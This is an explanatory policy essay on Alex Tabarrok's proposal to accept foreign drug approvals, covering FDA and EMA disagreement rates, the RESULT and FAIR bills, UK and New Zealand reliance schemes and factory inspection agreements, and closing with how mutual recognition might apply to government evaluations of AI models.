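# Accepting foreign drug approvals as a model for mutual recognition of AI evaluations

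## Tabarrok's case for accepting foreign drug approvals

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first persuade a regulator to approve it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the application and the European Commission grants the licence. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides. Each asks whether the drug is safe, whether it works and whether the company can make it to a consistent quality. Each also judges the drug for a particular use, so a drug can be approved for one disease and rejected for another. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials that the company pays for and runs, often using a design it has discussed with the regulator. Because companies sell in many countries, several regulators review much the same trial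 evidence.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for more than twenty years that this repetition causes deaths, and that the United States should treat a drug as approved once a trusted foreign regulator has approved it. Recognition means accepting another authority's decision in place of one's own. Reliance is weaker, because an authority uses another's review as evidence but still makes its own decision. Reciprocity strictly means recognition in both directions, though Tabarrok and the American bills that follow his idea also use the word for one-way recognition. A trusted regulator is one on a country's list of foreign authorities whose decisions it will accept.

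Governments now test artificial intelligence (AI) models as well as drugs. An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run such tests on advanced models. Some policy writers want countries to accept one another's results, though most of them don't mention drugs.

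### From reciprocity to "peer approval"

Tabarrok first proposed accepting foreign drug approvals with Daniel Klein, a fellow economist, on their website FDAReview.org. He reprinted the passage in *UK to Adopt Pharmaceutical Reciprocity!*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Under their proposal, a drug approved in either the United States or Britain, for example, would gain immediate approval in the other. The United States would make the same arrangement with other countries that have a proven record of approving safe drugs, including Canada, Japan, Australia and most of western Europe. Patients would get drugs sooner, and the FDA could examine drugs faster and more thoroughly because it would not have to review those its partners had already reviewed. Companies could also choose where to apply, so the FDA would have to compete for their business. Klein and Tabarrok would prefer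 to abolish compulsory approval and offer recognition as a smaller reform.

Tabarrok often uses sunscreens as an example. An early Marginal Revolution post cited eight sunscreen ingredients that had waited at the FDA for years, some for up to a decade, while people abroad used them. It added that 27 American states accept a German driving licence. He returned to the subject in another post there, *Deadly Precaution* (2024), arguing that many American sunscreens would fail the European standard for protection against UVA, the longer-wavelength light that contributes to melanoma. The example fits his proposal less well than he suggests because, as he explains in the same post, the European Union regulates sunscreens as cosmetics, so there is usually no European drug approval for the FDA to recognise.

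More was at stake in his examples from the pandemic. By early 2021, British regulators had authorised AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine but the FDA had not. Tabarrok called this "a tragedy and dereliction of duty of epic proportions", in a passage the economist Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib. Readers of Sumner's post objected that AstraZeneca had not applied to the FDA, and one replied that the agency had told the company to wait for results from its American trial. Tabarrok also wrote on Marginal Revolution that Germany had approved more than 50 rapid tests for home use and the United States fewer than a handful. German shops sold five tests for 3.75 euros, while Americans paid 10 to 20 dollars for one.

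Tabarrok calls a country's insistence on making its own decision, when competent regulators elsewhere have already made it, "regulatory nationalism". He argues that most countries cannot evaluate drugs as the FDA or the EMA does and in practice follow them, but few admit it, and keeping up the pretence takes time. His post quotes Adar Poonawalla, chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, who had 70 million vaccine doses that he could not ship because the buyers' regulators had not yet approved them.

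By 2024 Tabarrok was calling the idea "peer approval", and *Deadly Precaution* proposes a milder version than the original. It says that a drug or device approved by a regulator that the World Health Organization considers stringent "ought to be fast-tracked" in the United States. The FDA would still make the decision, so the proposal is closer to reliance than to recognition.

By February 2026 his complaint had changed again. In Marginal Revolution's *I Regret to Inform You that the FDA is FDAing Again*, he attacked the FDA for refusing even to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Moderna had run Phase 3 trials with more than 43,000 participants, and says the FDA accepted the trial design in April 2024. Regulators in the European Union, Canada and Australia had all agreed to review the application, and Tabarrok called the American stance "medical nationalism". CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to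 review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* records that the FDA later reversed itself. Recognition would not have helped Moderna at that point, because no foreign regulator on his list had yet approved the vaccine. But the episode adds a reason for recognition that his early posts lack, since foreign approvals would protect patients when their own regulator's leadership turns against a whole class of products.

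### The argument and its arithmetic

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, part of the FDAReview.org site, begins the case by arguing that officials are blamed more for allowing a harmful drug than for disallowing a good one. When a harmful drug reaches the market, its victims can be identified, reporters interview their families and Congress holds hearings. Patients who die because a good drug is late rarely know that it existed. Officials who value their careers will therefore lean towards refusal. Bad approvals also tend to be corrected, since injuries lead to complaints and withdrawals, whereas a wrongful delay can last for years without protest.

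The site includes an anecdote from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign, fearing how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

Tabarrok calls the people who die waiting for drug approvals the "invisible graveyard". Senator Ted Cruz borrowed the phrase in 2015 when he introduced the RESULT Act, a bill to recognize foreign approvals. In a Marginal Revolution post about work by the economist Casey Mulligan, Tabarrok added that people who lack a vaccine turn to substitutes that nobody has to test in a trial, such as closing schools or postponing medical appointments, and that regulators rarely count this harm.

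European regulators face public blame too, so blame alone gives no reason to trust foreign regulators. But if every regulator leans towards refusal, a country that accepts the earliest approval from any of them offsets that bias.

In *The FDA and Magical Thinking*, a Marginal Revolution post replying to critics of the Cruz bill, Tabarrok also argues that repeating a lengthy approval process is wasteful when the FDA and its foreign counterpart both sometimes err. He cites research on the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the 1992 law under which companies help pay for FDA reviews. The law shortened approval by about ten months, and Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Vernon and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent cut in approval times raises spending on drug research by 1.4 to 2 percent. These findings are good grounds for thinking that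 speed matters, but they do not test recognition, because the FDA still carried out all of those reviews.

Nothing in this requires the FDA to be worse than its peers. Tabarrok reports that Europeans are as horrified by the thought of automatically accepting FDA approvals as Americans are by the reverse, and Sumner observes that the world's regulators cannot all be the best. What matters is how much a second review adds to a competent first one. Put as a formula, which neither economist does, a second review is worth its delay only if

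p × L > D × B

Here p is the chance that the second review stops a harmful drug that the first passed, L is the harm avoided by stopping it, D is the delay in years, and B is the benefit lost per year of delay.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose a heart drug would save 2,000 life-years annually and a second review delays it by six months. The delay loses 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 life-years. Suppose also that a harmful drug would destroy 20,000 life-years before doctors noticed and the regulator withdrew it. If the second review catches such a drug one time in fifty, it saves 0.02 × 20,000 = 400 life-years on average, so patients would do better without the review. The review would break even if it caught one time in twenty. If the new drug barely improves on existing treatment and saves only 200 life-years annually, the delay loses 100 life-years, and the same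 one-in-fifty review is worth having.

Two of these quantities, p and D, are easy to overstate. The rate at which regulators disagree is higher than p, because a regulator can refuse a drug by mistake or because of a factory problem that the company later fixes. D is the time between the foreign approval and the domestic one, which may be far shorter than the domestic review if the two reviews overlap. The formula also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user.

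### How often the FDA and the EMA disagree

The most direct evidence on p comes from the EMA and the FDA themselves. Kashoki and colleagues, in *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (2019), examined 107 applications that both agencies had decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91 percent of first decisions and on 98 percent after companies resubmitted. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA initially turned down eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight. Two drugs were ultimately approved by the EMA but not the FDA: corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

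The EMA and the FDA disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about efficacy, according to the EMA, and next most often because companies had submitted different clinical data to them. Companies often applied in Europe later, with more mature results. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it usually relied on data that the EMA had already seen during its first review.

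Two lasting disagreements in 107 suggest that p is around 2 percent at most. The true figure is probably lower, since the FDA objected to ataluren because the evidence of benefit was weak, not because it had proof of harm. However, the sample leaves out drugs that a company submitted to only one agency. The two regulators also talk constantly, and each still reviews everything. Nobody knows whether the European review would stay as careful without an American review alongside it.

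Newer and larger counts show less overlap between the two agencies' approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 583 new drugs approved by the FDA and 424 by the EMA between 2013 and 2023. Both agencies approved 347 of them within the period, while the FDA alone approved 185 and the EMA alone 42. Much of this gap has nothing to do with scientific judgement, because some drugs take national routes to the European market and some companies never apply. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, found that 271 of 814 FDA approvals for rare-disease treatments had no European authorisation by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only nine of these, and companies had never submitted most of the others.

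Regulators do differ where the evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues' *FDA first to global follow-on* examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved through expedited routes between 2019 and 2023. In 19 of 28 later European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials but departed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis.

Tabarrok dismisses the claim that the FDA's standards are higher, a common defence of a second review, as national pride. For new drugs, the record supports him. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* matched 21 cancer approvals that rested on limited data and found that the EMA had withheld approval from four and the FDA from one. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain. Lau and Seifert recount that the EMA rejected it after the company had ended both main trials early for futility.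 In other cases the FDA was stricter. For example, it rejected roxadustat, an anaemia drug that the EMA had approved, because of the risk of blood clots.

The case for recognition is weaker for old drugs. Supporters sometimes cite ambroxol, a cough medicine that Europeans have bought since the late 1970s. Jabberwocking's *Ambroxol is not a miracle drug* quotes European assessors who found that its effects were modest and that the original trials would not meet current requirements. Recognising that approval would mean accepting the standards of fifty years ago. Recognising only approvals granted on modern evidence would avoid the problem, but it would exclude some of the products that Tabarrok's allies most want to admit.

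### Whether the FDA is already fast

Speed is the more serious objection. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research body, compares six large regulators each year. According to RAPS, it found median approval times for 2024 of 290 days in Japan, 356 at the FDA and 430 at the EMA. Walder Wyss' *Swissmedic* (2026) puts the EMA's median for 2025 at 448 days. The gap used to be wider for cancer drugs. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that the median review between 2010 and 2019 took 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe.

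Companies also tend to apply in America first. Papanicolas and colleagues, whose study RAPS summarised, followed 241 drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 and found that 70 percent went to the FDA first and 27 percent to the EMA. The typical new drug therefore has no foreign approval to recognise when the FDA decides, so D is zero or negative and Americans gain nothing from recognition.

Tabarrok answers that the case never depended on the FDA being slow. Readers of Sumner's post made the point more precisely. One argued that few drugs win approval abroad before they do in America. Another replied that whenever one does, any further wait is a loss, however quick the FDA may be on average. Both are right, so the benefit to Americans comes from the few drugs that are approved abroad first.

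Some of the exceptions are very long. *Trusted Abroad, Blocked at Home*, by Jeffrey Singer and Bautista Vivanco of the libertarian Cato Institute, compared American and Canadian databases and identified 69 drugs sold in Canada but not in the United States. Canadians had been able to get them for 25.5 years on average. Often the manufacturer had decided that American sales would not cover the cost of the trials the FDA wanted. The maker of one sunscreen ingredient, bemotrizinol, first applied in 2005, and according to PolitiFact (2026), the FDA approved it in June 2026, more than two decades later. In cases like these, D is decades long. B is harder to judge, and may be small where a patient has a good alternative, as Americans with Fabry disease do for one of the drugs on the Cato list.

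Other countries would benefit more than the United States. Papanicolas and colleagues measured the time between a drug's first submission anywhere and its submission to each regulator. The median lag was zero at the FDA and 0.6 months at the EMA, but 7.9 months in Canada and 18.5 in Australia. These figures support Tabarrok's claim that the argument is "even stronger in the other direction", for countries that could accept American approvals.

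### Insulin icodec

Novo Nordisk's insulin icodec, sold as Awiqli, is injected once a week instead of daily. Regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and China approved it. The FDA declined to do so in July 2024, after its outside advisers concluded that the evidence did not show that the drug's benefits outweighed the risk of dangerously low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. Singer and Vivanco present this as a clear case of Americans being denied a treatment that the rest of the developed world trusts.

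They wrote before the FDA approved Awiqli (once-weekly insulin icodec). The FDA's earlier refusal letter asked about the manufacturing process as well as type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *Novo Nordisk's Awiqli (once-weekly insulin icodec) receives FDA approval*. Novo Nordisk resubmitted in September 2025 for type 2 diabetes only. The FDA approved that use on 26 March 2026, according to Consultant360's *FDA Approves Awiqli (Insulin Icodec-Abae) as Once-Weekly Basal Insulin*. The approval was based on four randomised trials with about 2,680 adults.

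For people with type 2 diabetes, the second review delayed the drug by about twenty months and reached the same conclusion as the foreign reviews. The company took fourteen of those months to resubmit. These patients mostly lost convenience, since daily insulin remained available. For people with type 1 diabetes, the FDA's caution may have prevented injuries, or it may have denied careful patients a trade-off they would gladly have accepted. The agencies had weighed a known risk differently. Reading the trials again would not have answered the manufacturing questions. A rule that adopted the whole foreign decision would have settled all three matters, including the one on which American reviewers had a specific objection. Recognizing approvals separately for each use would have accepted the type 2 approval and left type 1 for the FDA to decide.

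### Choosing the list, and Sumner's consent form

How much risk recognition adds depends on whose approvals count. Klein and William Davis asked economists about a rule that would automatically approve a drug in the United States if any one of five foreign agencies had approved it. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on FDA Reciprocity* (2016) reports that, of the 467 who had an opinion, 53 percent thought the rule would be an improvement and 29 percent disagreed. Miller supports recognition, but in *Pharmacy shelves are bare of many critical drugs* (2023) he asks whether companies would abandon the FDA and apply to whichever listed regulator was easiest.

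Accepting approvals from more regulators can raise the risk of admitting a harmful drug. If each of five regulators wrongly passed one harmful drug in twenty, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would pass such a drug about 23 percent of the time. In practice their mistakes overlap because they read the same trials, which makes a long list less dangerous and also means that a second review adds little. The case for recognition is therefore strongest among regulators that judge drugs in similar ways, which is a reason to keep the list short. Cowen, who favours the policy, warned in 2020 that adding Russia would "poison the well".

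Sumner's variant lets the patient decide. In an Econlib post of January 2021, he proposed that anyone in America could still take an FDA-approved drug, and could also take a drug approved by any of the top 20 advanced countries after signing a form acknowledging that the FDA had not approved it. All other drugs would stay banned. Tabarrok endorsed the plan. Sumner meant it partly as a test of motives, since a British expert's check should be enough if the purpose of the law is to protect people from drugs that no expert has checked.

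The form works well when regulators agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking, since an adult with diabetes can reasonably decide that for herself. It works less well when they disagree about facts. A signature shows that the patient knows the FDA has not approved the drug, but she may not know whether the agency found a safety problem or the manufacturer never applied. Printing the reason on the form would help, and for rejected drugs that information is available in the refusal letters the FDA has published since September 2025. However, the FDA cannot adopt Sumner's scheme or Tabarrok's on its own. As Jabberwocking points out in the dispute over ambroxol, only Congress can authorise such a scheme.

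## The bills in Congress and the recognition schemes already in force

Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Lee have sought that authority since December 2015, when they introduced the RESULT Act (Reciprocity Ensures Streamlined Use of Lifesaving Treatments). Tabarrok welcomed it in a Marginal Revolution post, *Senators Cruz and Lee Introduce Reciprocity Bill*. The bill has not become law. The United Kingdom and New Zealand have adopted their own rules for using foreign approvals, and the United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of drug factories.

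### How the RESULT Act would work

The latest Senate version, the *Reciprocity Ensures Streamlined Use of Lifesaving Treatments Act of 2025*, covers drugs, biological products such as vaccines, and medical devices. A company could ask the FDA for "reciprocal marketing approval", which would have the same legal force as an ordinary approval. The FDA would have to grant it if the company showed that:

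- at least one listed country allows the product on its market;
- the FDA has not already approved it;
- neither the FDA nor a listed country has withdrawn approval because of doubts about safety or effectiveness;
- the product is not a device that the FDA has banned;
- the United States has a public health or unmet medical need for it.

The bill takes its list of countries from a section of American drug law and adds the United Kingdom. That section names Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Africa, Switzerland and the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area. Congress wrote it to decide which foreign approvals would let an American company export a drug that the FDA had not approved, not to choose regulators whose reviews could replace the FDA's.

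The bill requires only one foreign approval, which could be a national approval from a single EU member. A reader of Tabarrok's post raised the case of Mediator, a French drug that by the reader's figures caused between 500 and 2,000 deaths before its withdrawal in 2009. Its French approval alone would have met the bill's first condition. The bill also sets no limit on the age of an approval, so ambroxol's approval from the 1970s would qualify.

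The company would submit an English translation of the dossier behind each listed country's authorisation, along with whatever the FDA needs to check the conditions above. The FDA would then have 30 days to decide and to agree the label with the company. It could require further studies after approval, but it could refuse a drug on scientific grounds only if it "affirmatively determines" that the drug is not safe and effective. The company would not have to prove that the drug is safe and effective, so the burden of proof would fall on the FDA. Normally it falls on the company, and the FDA takes about a year to judge the evidence. The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and a request still undecided after 30 days would not be approved automatically.

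The condition about medical need gives the FDA more discretion, because the bill does not define "need". For example, the FDA's 2024 refusal to approve once-weekly insulin would not have disqualified the drug, since only a withdrawn approval does that. But officials could have argued that Americans who already had daily insulin did not need a weekly version. Depending on how strictly the FDA read "need", the condition could exclude almost no drugs, or many whose main benefit is convenience.

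Congress could overturn a refusal, though not an approval, by joint resolution. This requires the president's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto, as the House of Representatives' manual of its rules explains, and not just the majority vote described in the 2015 release from Cruz's office, *Cruz, Lee Introduce the RESULT Act*. A president who disagreed with the FDA could usually press the health secretary to change the decision without waiting for Congress, so overrides would probably be rare. A smaller provision, which would require the FDA to send congressional committees a list of its refusals every month, may matter more. If officials delay drugs because nobody notices the patients who go without, as Tabarrok argues, publicizing refusals is a sensible remedy, though it would also show companies whom to lobby.

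Despite its name, the bill provides for one-way recognition. It does not require foreign regulators to accept FDA approvals, or make American recognition depend on their doing so. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, wrongly reported in 2015 that a drug approved in one jurisdiction would be available in the others.

### Eleven years in committee

The first version, S. 2388, was introduced on 10 December 2015 and went no further, according to ProPublica's bill tracker. Cruz reintroduced the bill in 2017 and 2019 (Center for Biosimilars, *Cruz Reintroduces Bill to Provide Reciprocal Access to Foreign Drugs*, 2019), and again in 2021 and 2023. Representative Chip Roy introduced the current House version on 26 February 2025, and Cruz and Lee followed with the matching Senate bill on 30 October. The tracking site Congress Docket shows no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee.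 Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) lists several bills that advanced in Congress last summer, mostly on generic drugs and biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines). None of them would recognise foreign approvals. The law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies expires in September 2027, and its renewal would give supporters of recognition another bill to amend.

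Representatives Pete Sessions, a Republican, and Scott Peters, a Democrat, introduced a narrower proposal in March, the *Fast-tracking Approval for Innovative Rare disease therapies Act* (2026), or FAIR Act. It covers only drugs for immediately life-threatening conditions. It names the EMA, the MHRA and Health Canada as trusted regulators, though the health secretary could add others. The FDA would again have 30 days. The bill would also let companies start American trials of drugs for these conditions based on a trusted regulator's permission for the same trial.

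Within its narrower scope, the FAIR Act goes further than the RESULT Act because it has no clause allowing the FDA to refuse a qualifying drug as unsafe or ineffective. The FDA could withdraw approval later if new evidence showed an unreasonable risk, or if the foreign regulator suspended its own approval. But American reviewers who found the same trials less convincing would have no clear ground for refusal. That could be a reasonable bargain for a patient who may die within months, since delay is so harmful. Unlike the RESULT Act, the FAIR Act also requires a report within five years on access, refusals and patient safety.

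Congress has been more cautious about sunscreens, which Tabarrok often cites. The Sunscreen Innovation Act of 2014 set deadlines for the FDA to rule on ingredients long sold abroad but left the decision to the agency, which replied that it needed more data. The FDA also kept the decision during the infant formula shortage of 2022, when it considered products already sold abroad. Congress suspended import tariffs, while the FDA let foreign manufacturers sell formula temporarily after checking each one's nutritional and safety information.

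### Who pays for the drugs

Rachel Sachs, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, criticised the RESULT Act within days of its introduction. In *Senator Cruz's RESULT Act Unlikely to Achieve Results*, she pointed out that the FDA was already faster than its peers, and that its slowness had sometimes protected Americans. Her main example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. It was widely sold in Europe, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it despite pressure from the manufacturer. Sachs also cited two recent examples, the obesity drug Acomplia and the lung drug Thelin, which European regulators approved and later lost confidence in because of serious side effects. The FDA never approved either drug.

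These cases show that a second review sometimes catches a harmful drug, but not how often. Thalidomide is weak evidence about today's regulators because European countries built much of their present system in response to it. Acomplia and Thelin are better evidence because both had passed a modern European review. The RESULT Act would have given the FDA 30 days to find the problem with each.

Sachs's more original objection concerns money. In *Senator Cruz's RESULT Act Contains a Particular View of the FDA's Role*, she argued that in many European countries and Japan, the public health system can bargain over the price of an approved drug or decline to pay for one that offers too little benefit. In the United States, the law often obliges Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, to cover whatever the FDA approves, so a strict FDA also holds down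 public spending. Sachs argued that if Congress accepted European approvals without giving public insurers similar powers, taxpayers would spend more on drugs of marginal benefit.

A drug can be safe and effective and still not be worth its price. Tabarrok's answer to the bill's critics, that repeating a competent review wastes time, does not address this. Cruz argued that recognition would lower prices by bringing in competitors and easing shortages, which is plausible for old generic medicines but not for a new drug under patent. Since 2022 Medicare has been able to negotiate some prices, but only for drugs that have been on the market for years. Congress could avoid the problem by recognising foreign approvals without requiring Medicare and Medicaid to cover the drugs. The United Kingdom and New Zealand, which use foreign approvals, have agencies that decide separately which drugs the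 public will pay for.

### The United Kingdom accepts one approval

EU drug approvals stopped applying automatically in the United Kingdom after it left the European Union. From 2021 to 2023 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, used a reliance route, basing its own licensing decisions on those of the European Commission. In January 2024 it replaced this route with the International Recognition Procedure, which also lets it rely on approvals from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

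A company needs approval from only one foreign regulator, whose full assessment report it gives to the MHRA. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days if the approval is less than two years old and the product is straightforward. It allows 110 days for approvals between two and ten years old and for harder cases such as gene therapies. Its reviewers can ask for more information or refuse if they find a serious problem, so the procedure is a form of reliance despite its name.

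British rules for medical devices come closer to recognition. *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the devices in use in Great Britain carry the CE mark, which shows that they meet European requirements. The MHRA has consulted on accepting the mark indefinitely. Britain and the United States have also agreed to work towards mutual recognition of device approvals, which would be strictly reciprocal, unlike anything in the RESULT Act.

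### New Zealand asks for two

New Zealand has gone furthest in accepting foreign approvals of medicines. Its regulator, Medsafe, already had a shorter review for drugs with one foreign approval, but David Seymour, the associate health minister, wanted a faster one. Under his "rule of two", Medsafe does only a minimal assessment if two recognised regulators have approved the same product. Inside Government's *Rule of Two to provide faster access to medicines* (2025) lists the recognised jurisdictions as Australia, Canada, the European Union, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The detailed rules took effect on 3 July 2026.

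Medsafe has ten working days to check that an application is complete. A decision must follow within 30 working days, not counting time the company spends answering questions. Medsafe's *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) requires the company to supply complete assessment reports from both foreign regulators, and neither approval may be more than four years old. Provisional approvals do not count. The route also excludes gene therapies, blood products, and new medicines specifically for children or pregnant women, because Medsafe thinks these need a judgement about local conditions.

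Medsafe mainly checks that the product is the same one the foreign regulators approved. This check is more than a formality. The Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) explains that companies often sell different versions of a medicine in different countries, and that some have tried to supply New Zealand with poor-quality batches, which a foreign approval does not prevent.

Medsafe also will not accept a drug on this route if any recognised regulator has rejected it, or withdrawn its approval, because of doubts about quality, safety or effectiveness, however many others have approved it. Between July 2024 and March 2026, the FDA's refusal would probably have kept once-weekly insulin off this route, whereas the RESULT Act would have let the company apply based on the European approval alone.

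The fast route is too new to have a record, but the older one-approval review shows how much time reliance can save. In a government release published by Scoop, Seymour said that about half of medicines went through this review, and that it took half as long as a full one. The ministry's figures for 2023–24 show a smaller saving of about a fifth. New drugs took 198 working days, compared with 244 under a full review, and generics took 218, compared with 284.

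Approval is not the main obstacle to new medicines in New Zealand. The ministry cites industry research showing that the country had registered only 131 of 441 new medicines launched internationally between 2011 and 2020. The ministry blames the small market and slow public funding far more than Medsafe, the regulator. Medicines that did win public funding had waited an average of 822 days for it after registration, so saving a few months at Medsafe does little for patients who depend on that funding.

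### One approval or two

The British and New Zealand rules rest on different assumptions about how regulators make mistakes. Suppose that six regulators review the same harmful drug, and that each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵, or 10.8 percent, which leaves about 0.6 percent for two or more. A rule that requires two approvals is then about one-twentieth as likely to accept the drug as a rule that requires only one.

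Regulators read the same trials, though, so their mistakes overlap. A trial too short to reveal a rare liver injury misleads them all. If all the mistakes came from this shared evidence, the six regulators would be right or wrong together, so the chance of at least one wrong approval would fall to 2 percent and the chance of at least two would rise to 2 percent. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which misleading evidence causes all six to err 1 percent of the time and separate mistakes bring each regulator's total to 2 percent.

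| Source of the mistakes | At least one wrong approval | At least two wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Each regulator separately | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Half shared, half separate | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Shared evidence only | 2% | 2% |

Asking for a second approval thus protects patients against one careless or unusually lenient regulator, but not against a misleading trial. It also makes patients wait for the second regulator. Medicines fall somewhere in the middle of the table, since regulators read the same trials differently, as the research on cancer drugs that RAPS reported shows.

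Regulators increasingly divide the review of a drug among themselves. In the Access Consortium, for example, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can each assess part of an application and then issue separate approvals. Companies wanted two such approvals to satisfy the rule of two, but Medsafe refused because each part might have had only one careful reader. It will count both approvals only if two independent reports cover every part of the application. Otherwise, the company needs an approval from a regulator outside the group.

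Medsafe's position shows that the more regulators rely on one another, the fewer independent reviews remain to rely on. The ministry warned that other regulators might stop sharing data with New Zealand if it became a "free rider" that contributed no reviews. A small country can free-ride without much effect on the total number of reviews, but if the FDA did so, the world would lose one of its most thorough reviewers.

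### Why factory inspections were easier

The most developed two-way scheme covers factory inspections rather than drug approvals. American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same plants to check that they followed good manufacturing practice, the rules on cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. In 1998 the two sides agreed to accept each other's inspections once the FDA had found each European country's inspectorate equivalent to its own. The FDA had finished few of these assessments when the three-year transition period ended, and the medicines part of the agreement never came fully into operation.

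Two changes made the agreement workable. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to recognise foreign inspections, and American officials later began observing the audits that European inspectorates carry out on one another. Under the revised agreement of 2017, an inspectorate had to be capable of carrying out inspections that met American requirements, but its whole system did not have to match the FDA's. The FDA could also accept countries one at a time. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and all 28 EU members by July 2019. European importers could then stop retesting batches that American manufacturers had already tested. Both sides kept the right to inspect any factory themselves.

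The agreement succeeded partly because inspectors answer a narrower question than drug reviewers do. Inspectors in different countries can use similar written rules to check whether a plant keeps its equipment clean, which is mostly a matter of fact. Drug reviewers must judge whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, and their answer also depends on how much risk they will tolerate. Even cooperation on factory inspections takes effort to maintain. In a separate international programme on suppliers of active ingredients, regulators have made only moderate progress in sharing their reports, and their joint inspections recently fell by half, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*.

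### The FDA shares its files

The FDA took two steps towards closer cooperation in 2026, neither of which commits it to accepting a foreign decision. One was a staff exchange with the MHRA, announced in June, which places one FDA official at the MHRA's headquarters in London and one British official at the FDA's in Maryland. They will work on joint projects in areas such as rare diseases, medical devices and artificial intelligence.

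In November the FDA announced the Global Reliance Disclosure Program, which gives companies nearly complete copies of the agency's reviews to pass on to regulators abroad. The programme began on 30 October with lenacapavir, a drug that treats and prevents HIV. For now it covers only drugs reviewed under the American government's overseas HIV programme, but the FDA plans to extend it to all novel drugs and biological products in January 2027. EconoTimes' *FDA Opens Review-File Sharing Program for Eligible Drug Applicants* (2026) explains that a company must ask for its copy within ten days of approval and confirm that it wants the copy for a foreign application.

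This could remove a practical obstacle to schemes like New Zealand's. Companies need full reports to use the rule of two, but they had told Medsafe that they could not always get them, or received them with passages blacked out. The company still decides whether to request the file and where to send it, so a foreign regulator depends on the applicant for the evidence. Regulators abroad can also use the FDA's work to reach their own decisions sooner, but the FDA has not promised to use theirs.

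## What mutual recognition of AI evaluations would involve

A country could accept another's test method, its test result or its decision to allow a model's release, and these are very different commitments. Most proposals for sharing AI evaluations would share evidence rather than decisions, as the FDA's file-sharing programme does, even when their supporters call this mutual recognition.

### Methods, results and decisions

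Suppose a British institute tests whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Another country accepts the method if it agrees that the tasks, tools and scoring are a fair measure, though it may still run the test itself. It accepts the result if it trusts the British score instead of repeating the test. It accepts the decision if it lets people use the model because Britain has allowed it. Two countries can agree on a score and still disagree about whether it is too high to release the model, just as American and European reviewers read the same insulin trials and disagreed about using the drug for type 1 diabetes.

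Tabarrok wants the United States to accept foreign regulators' decisions, but AI institutes make very few decisions. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and the developer decides what to do with the findings. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. UK AISI has no power to block a release either. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, it found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, is an exception because it can investigate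 developers who break the rules.

The agreement on factory inspections is a closer precedent for AI evaluations than Tabarrok's proposal, because an inspector reports on a plant but does not license the drugs it makes. AI institutes could likewise accept each other's findings after assessing one another, as the FDA assessed the European inspectorates.

However, factory inspectors apply detailed written rules, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an international network of institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, agreed on principles covering reproducibility and transparency. The UK AI Security Institute listed open questions, such as whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Later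 guidance from the network covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them. This is progress towards accepting methods, which has to come before accepting results.

### What companies and researchers have proposed

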